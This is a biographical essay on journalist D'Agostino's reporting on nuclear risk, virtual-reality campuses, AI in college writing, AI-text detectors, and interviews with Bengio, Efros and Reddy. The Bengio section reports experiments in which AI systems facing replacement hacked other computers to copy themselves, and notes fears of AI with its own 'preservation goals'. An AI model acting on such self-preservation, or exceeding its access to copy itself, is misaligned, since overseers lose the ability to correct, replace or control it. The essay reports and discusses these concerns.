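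The case for talks is that North Korea can keep adding to its stock of bomb material as long as nobody negotiates a limit. But an offer made just after a restart may teach North Korea that restarting gets results. The quotation is too short to show how D'Agostino weighed these arguments, but it does show that her role had changed since the Quanta interviews, where she asked questions and left opinions to her guests.

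Her own articles for the Bulletin also connect nuclear weapons to other subjects. She wrote an opinion piece about the Doomsday Clock, an article with Thomas Gaulkin on nuclear energy and its links to nuclear weapons, and another, alone, on climate change and nuclear risk. The Bulletin files one of her interviews under artificial intelligence, climate change and nuclear weapons.

### Women as sources and authors

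D'Agostino told Henrich that she relished chances to have more women and underrepresented mathematicians and scientists serve as sources for her stories or write their own, and that journalism had "room for improvement" in this respect. She had a practical reason to care from Darden, who spoke to students around the country and heard from young women that they hadn't known women did such work. Darden's NASA colleague Mary Jackson told her that a supervisor had marked Jackson down for spending too much time in schools, so Darden made her own visits without telling anyone at work where she was going.

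D'Agostino had already acted on the second half of her aim by editing the EDGE collection of writing by women mathematicians. Her interviewees at Quanta were more mixed. Two of the five up to January 2021, Howard and Darden, were women, but the two she interviewed later, Alexei Efros and Raj Reddy, are men. Seven interviewees are too few to show much, and a magazine's editors also help decide whom it features.

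Her interest in the pioneers of computing probably worked against the aim. Rivest, Knuth, Cerf and Reddy have all won the Turing Award, the field's highest honor. Only three women had received it by 2021, so a writer who looks for interviewees among its winners will mostly find men.

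## Technology reporting at Inside Higher Ed and interviews with AI researchers

Inside Higher Ed hired D'Agostino from the Bulletin as a technology and innovation reporter, according to Talking Biz News, a website about business journalism. The site's announcement is undated, but she was still at the Bulletin in September 2021, and Inside Higher Ed published her article on virtual-reality campuses on August 3, 2022. She was already covering technology in higher education when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

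### College in the metaverse

D'Agostino opens the August article in a Fisk University laboratory that exists only in virtual reality, where students pass around a human heart, enlarge it to eight feet tall and step inside to diagnose it. Inside Higher Ed (2022) reported that students at ten universities were due to attend "metaversities" that fall, meeting their professors through headsets on a virtual campus. A college could start one for $20,000 to $100,000, though the lower price bought a generic campus rather than a replica of its own.

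The best evidence in favor came from Morehouse College in Atlanta, which had piloted virtual-reality courses in 2021. Grade point averages in its virtual-reality world history class were 10 percent higher (a 3.3 instead of a 3.0, for example) than in the same class taught over Zoom at the time or face to face the year before. D'Agostino uses the result to support a claim that students retain more in virtual reality, made by Steve Grubbs, whose company VictoryXR supplied the technology. But course grades don't measure retention, which would require testing the students again later. She also doesn't say how many students took part or whether they had chosen the headset version, so keener students may account for some of the gain.

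She also quotes a critic, Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, who worried about what companies would do with the data. A headset could record how far a student's pupils widen at the sight of a product, which reveals more than a click does. Grubbs said his company had a strong bias toward academic freedom. Eisikovits answered that market pressure makes trust irrelevant, and that people who had trusted Facebook and Google were not very happy about it. D'Agostino sided with him on this point, noting that Zoom had canceled controversial events organized by universities.

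D'Agostino did not mention that Facebook's parent company, Meta, was helping to pay for the campuses, as EdSurge's *With Money From Facebook, 10 Colleges Turn Their Campuses into ‘Metaversities’* (2022) had reported two months earlier. This would have strengthened Eisikovits's case, because one of the companies he cited as a warning was already involved.

### Writing assignments and AI

D'Agostino apparently wrote her article on AI and college writing before ChatGPT came out, since she discusses OpenAI and an essay generator called Moonbeam but never mentions the chatbot. Her main example is an experiment by Paul Fyfe, who teaches English at North Carolina State University. He told his students to "cheat" by working AI-generated text into their final essays and then reflect on the experience. According to Inside Higher Ed, 87 percent of them found this far more complicated than writing the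 paper themselves.

D'Agostino suggests that writing with AI may therefore be a collaboration that demands intellectual work. It did for these students, but Fyfe had asked them to blend the machine's prose with their own, and a student who just wants a finished essay can skip that step. In a counterexample that she reports herself, Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania gave Moonbeam a three-word title, with one word misspelled, and got back what he considered a credible undergraduate essay.

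Her sources disagreed about what teachers should do. Michael Mindzak, an education professor at Brock University in Ontario, suggested considering a return to essays written in class. Ted Underwood, an English professor at the University of Illinois, thought that policing students' use of AI would be like micromanaging calculators in a mathematics class instead of moving on to more advanced mathematics. The comparison works less well for writing because, as D'Agostino points out, people write to learn as well as to report what they have learned, and a student whose essay is written entirely by a program can end up doing neither. Even Moonbeam's founder, John Shahawy, told her he didn't want AI to replace critical thinking.

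D'Agostino disagreed with instructors who had told colleagues there was nothing to worry about, partly because the computing power used in AI was doubling about every six months, compared with every 14 months for supercomputers. Over five years, the faster rate gives a thousandfold increase and the slower one about twentyfold. She mistakenly called the slower rate Moore's law, which concerns the number of transistors on a chip and has a doubling time closer to two years. More computing power also doesn't translate directly into better essays. But she was right to warn against complacency, as ChatGPT soon showed.

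In "Designing Assignments in the ChatGPT Era," she reported that Boris Steipe, a molecular geneticist at the University of Toronto, had given ChatGPT questions from his bioinformatics course and judged its answers as good as his own. Private School Review's *Designing Assignments In The ChatGPT Era* reprints the passage with approval. Steipe still encouraged students to use ChatGPT, but he founded the Sentient Syllabus Project on three principles: AI should not be able to pass a course, its contributions must be attributed and true, and its use should be open and documented.

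Steipe explained in Maclean's that teachers could stop grading for eloquence and grade students on the quality of their questions and on how they improve on the chatbot's answer. This is hard to do, because if the answers are already as good as the professor's, few students will be able to improve on them. The next model may also easily pass a course that the current one can't. The rules about attribution and openness, by contrast, apply however good the models get.

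### Detecting AI writing

Many teachers wanted to know whether a student or a machine had written an essay. In *AI Writing Detection*, D'Agostino (2023) explained how GPTZero, an early detector, was meant to help them find out. Edward Tian, a senior at Princeton, built it in a few days over the winter break, and hundreds of thousands of people had used it within weeks of its release on January 2.

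GPTZero relied on two measures, perplexity and burstiness. Perplexity is a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it gave the words in a two-word text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean would be 1/4, and the perplexity would be the inverse, 4. Predictable prose has low perplexity, which suggests that a machine wrote it. Burstiness tracks how perplexity changes over a text. Tian said that human writing has sudden spikes, while a graph of machine writing looks "pretty boring."

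Diyi Yang, a computer scientist at Stanford, pointed out that an AI could evade detection by inserting typos. The opposite mistake, in which a detector flags human writing as AI-generated, matters more to an honest student. Underwood had told D'Agostino that academic writing had become too bound up in a predictable pattern, and a student who has mastered that pattern may well write low-perplexity prose.

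D'Agostino reported that OpenAI's own detector was about 95 percent accurate on text from GPT-2, an older model, and that OpenAI considered this too low for the tool to be used alone. She didn't work out what such a figure would mean for a college. Suppose that AI wrote 100 out of 1,000 essays and that a detector classifies both kinds correctly 95 percent of the time. It would flag 95 of the AI essays and 45 of the 900 written by students, so almost a third of the accused students would be innocent.

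This strongly supports Tian and Anna Mills, an English instructor at the College of Marin, who argued in the article that teachers shouldn't use detectors to catch and punish students. Nestor Pereira of Miami Dade College wanted to use them to start conversations. D'Agostino told readers that Pereira had endorsed a commercial product with a built-in detector and said he wasn't paid for it. She didn't mention that another source, Joseph Helble, the president of Lehigh University, had endorsed her book. The omission is minor, since she quoted him only on how colleges should rethink teaching and assessment in response to ChatGPT.

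When D'Agostino wrote, the plagiarism-detection company Turnitin was still developing its AI detector. Local News Matters later reported that Turnitin released it within six months of ChatGPT's debut. Educators were still arguing about such tools in 2026. According to *AI Detection and Accountability*, a chapter in an online textbook, detectors work best on essays that AI wrote entirely and are less reliable when a student wrote part of the text, as Fyfe's students did. The chapter also cites a 2026 paper by Mark Bassett, who argues that detectors have no place in a fair disciplinary process because nobody can see how they produce their results.

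### The Spencer Fellowship

On March 30, 2023, Columbia Journalism School (2023) named D'Agostino one of four Spencer fellows for the coming academic year. She planned to examine the rapid spread of AI in American university life, including its risks and benefits for students and society. The fellowship was non-residential, so she could stay in New Hampshire, and it paid $43,000 plus project expenses. Her profile on the Spencer Fellows website describes the project but lists no resulting article or book. In October 2023, during the fellowship year, she published interviews with two AI researchers, though neither was mainly about universities.

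### Yoshua Bengio

One of the two was Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who won the Turing Award for his part in developing deep learning, the technique behind systems like ChatGPT. D'Agostino had already quoted him in her January article on detectors. He told her by email that AI would almost certainly learn to write text nearly indistinguishable from a person's, and he recommended occasional oral exams. He added that by the time nobody could detect machine writing, machines should be good enough to run more frequent exams.

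Bengio did not sound alarmed in those remarks, but he was changing his mind. *Time* reported that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he explained that for most of his career he had ignored the possibility that others would use his research harmfully, because the results seemed so far from human abilities. He now called this short-sighted and thought he had also paid too little attention to the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. He had once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

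D'Agostino's interview with Yoshua Bengio, *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio*, appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, her former employer, and in Wired. The Bulletin's headline featured his call for a "humanity defense organization." She and Bengio discussed taboos among AI researchers and why the leading ones disagree about the risks. Bengio's own history suggests that they disagree partly because researchers who believe human-level AI is far away have little reason to study its dangers. He told Maclean's that the hardest part, psychologically, was arguing with friends in the field who dismissed what he considered cautious reasoning about the future as speculation.

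According to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization*, Bengio feared that AI was developing faster than governments could regulate it and that a few companies could turn their control of it into economic and political power. He thought an organization to defend humanity could reduce the danger. The organization might need powerful AI of its own, which could concentrate power in the same way unless many countries had a say in running the organization.

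He also told D'Agostino that regulation could make a catastrophe less likely or, equivalently, "push back the time when something really bad is going to happen." If a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance each year, the average wait is 50 years and the chance of one within a decade is about 18 percent. Halving the yearly risk doubles the average wait to 100 years and cuts the ten-year chance to just under 10 percent. But if the yearly risk never falls, even a small one makes a catastrophe nearly certain over time, so a delay helps most if people use it to make AI safer.

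Bengio has since tried to do that by launching LawZero, a nonprofit that develops technical approaches to AI safety, in June 2025. He was still issuing warnings that fall, when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* his fear that companies were building machines with "preservation goals" of their own. On a World Economic Forum podcast, Bengio described experiments in which AI systems about to be replaced behaved badly, for instance by hacking other computers to copy themselves.

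By January 2026 Bengio was more hopeful about this danger. Fortune's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio believes he's found a technical fix* reported that he thought his latest research pointed to a technical solution to the biggest safety risks. He was still concerned about misuse. Business Today (2026) reported that he warned that month that technology for designing medicines could also be used to design pathogens, and that he called for international "red lines" like those for nuclear weapons. The two positions are consistent, because an AI with no goals of its own could still help someone make a weapon.

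### Alexei Efros

D'Agostino's other interviewee that October, Alexei Efros, was far less worried. Efros, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how computers interpret images. As a graduate student, he found a way to fill holes in photographs, for example by replacing a dumpster in a redwood forest with natural-looking trees. Adobe later adopted a version of the method for Photoshop.

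The best part of Quanta Magazine's *The Computing Pioneer Helping AI See* came from an unplanned question. When Efros said self-driving cars were exciting for somebody who doesn't drive, D'Agostino asked, "Wait, you don't drive?" He explained that he doesn't see well enough, and she asked whether this had influenced his research. He said it had never been his motive but might have given him an unusual intuition. Because he used memories of similar scenes to fill in what he couldn't see, he suspected that vision depends less on pixels and more on memory.

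Computers usually learn to see differently from people. A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that record the color of each pixel. Engineers run billions of unrelated photographs through a model in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. They go through the collection repeatedly, then stop adjusting the model and put it to use. A person instead sees a continuous stream in which each moment resembles the last and none repeats.

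A frozen model can fail when conditions change. Efros gave the example of a self-driving car trained in California and tested in Minnesota, where it encounters snow for the first time. D'Agostino compared this to banks' warnings that past performance may not predict future earnings, and Efros said that was exactly the problem. Engineers mostly deal with it by collecting enough data to cover nearly every situation, but they still miss rare events.

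D'Agostino guessed that showing computers videos instead of still images wouldn't be enough. Efros agreed, because the model also has to keep adapting. His group was working on test-time training, in which a model continues learning while in use. Nobody labels what a car's camera records on the road, so the model needs tasks whose answers are in the footage itself. For instance, software can hide part of each frame, have the model predict the missing part from the rest, and use the error to adjust the model. A model that gets better at filling in snowy scenes may also get better at recognizing a road in them. Efros said researchers were making progress but were "not quite there yet."

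ChatGPT had made him think less of human originality. People mostly speak in phrases they have heard before, he said, and most of the time a chatbot could replace them without anyone noticing. Tian had told D'Agostino nearly the opposite in January, saying that computers only regurgitate patterns and that human writing has something beautiful in it. Both may be partly right, since people can reuse familiar phrases most of the time and still sometimes write something new.

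When D'Agostino asked whether he worried about the risks of AI, Efros replied that the biggest danger to civilization came from people. He raised a hand to his head for Vladimir Putin, then lowered it to his shoulders for climate change and to his feet for AI. He was ranking the dangers by how pressing they were in 2023, which doesn't show that AI is safe. Some of Bengio's fears were also about what people would do with AI. D'Agostino asked only whether Efros really didn't worry at all. As a former editor of nuclear-risk coverage, she might have asked whether AI could make the wars he feared more dangerous.

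### Raj Reddy

D'Agostino asked tougher questions in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Pioneer With Provocative Plans for Humanity* (2024), an interview with Raj Reddy, whom she met at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum. Reddy grew up in an Indian village, in a home without electricity or running water, and won the Turing Award for his work on large AI systems.

Reddy was optimistic about AI partly because it could make people more productive. If AI lets everyone do a day's work in an hour, he argued, people could do ten times as much work and create ten times as much wealth. Governments could direct some of the extra effort to places that lack food, water or power, for instance by having displaced workers install solar cells in villages. He wanted workers displaced by AI to keep their full earnings for ten years, after which the guarantee would gradually fall to half. Companies that refused to cooperate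 would pay higher taxes, which would fund retraining.

D'Agostino asked Reddy how he would keep the gains from going only to the wealthy. He said that inequality would always exist, but that more wealth means more money and opportunities for more people. When he was a child, most people in his village had no shirts, and now everyone there dresses well. The example shows that growth can reach the poor, but not that growth from AI will. If two people earn $1,000 and $99,000, their combined income grows tenfold, to $1 million, whether both earn ten times as much or the richer one gets the entire increase. Reddy's answer therefore depends on the taxes and guarantees as well as productivity.

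He also said that AI's heavy use of electricity would be temporary, because governments could cap companies' share of the national supply and force them to find more efficient methods.

Reddy's most contentious idea was to prevent pandemic lockdowns by having governments monitor everyone's health through smartwatches. D'Agostino asked whether he worried about authoritarian governments. He replied that nobody considers a driver's license authoritarian, though a license doesn't continuously send the government data about the driver's body. He also said that people would share data only if they opted in, but he wanted to make the watch compulsory and to require a clean health record to board a bus during a pandemic.

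Reddy defended such rules as laws made by a democratic system, then named two monarchies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, as places that might adopt them first. D'Agostino didn't point out either contradiction in the published interview, which Quanta condensed. She did ask, "Isn't this just a bit fantastical?" and added that companies and governments had famously misused technology, especially among marginalized people. Reddy answered that technology has always caused problems and that rules eventually catch up, as they did with cars.

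D'Agostino was making her own claims when she remarked on misuse and told Reddy that technology companies aren't known for altruism. Both claims fit the concerns about data and profit in her metaverse article. They show that she distrusts the industry's motives, but not whether she shares Bengio's fear of losing control of AI or Efros's lack of concern. She asked Reddy, the optimist, challenging questions, perhaps because she disagreed with him or perhaps to get fuller answers.

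### The record since 2024

The Reddy interview, published on December 4, 2024, is D'Agostino's latest documented work. Quanta Magazine lists her as a contributing writer, and its author page showed nothing newer in October 2025. Her last dated staff title, from Columbia's March 2023 announcement, is technology reporter at Inside Higher Ed. A May 2026 copy of her Wikipedia entry still listed her as an associate editor at the Bulletin, the job she had left for Inside Higher Ed about four years earlier.
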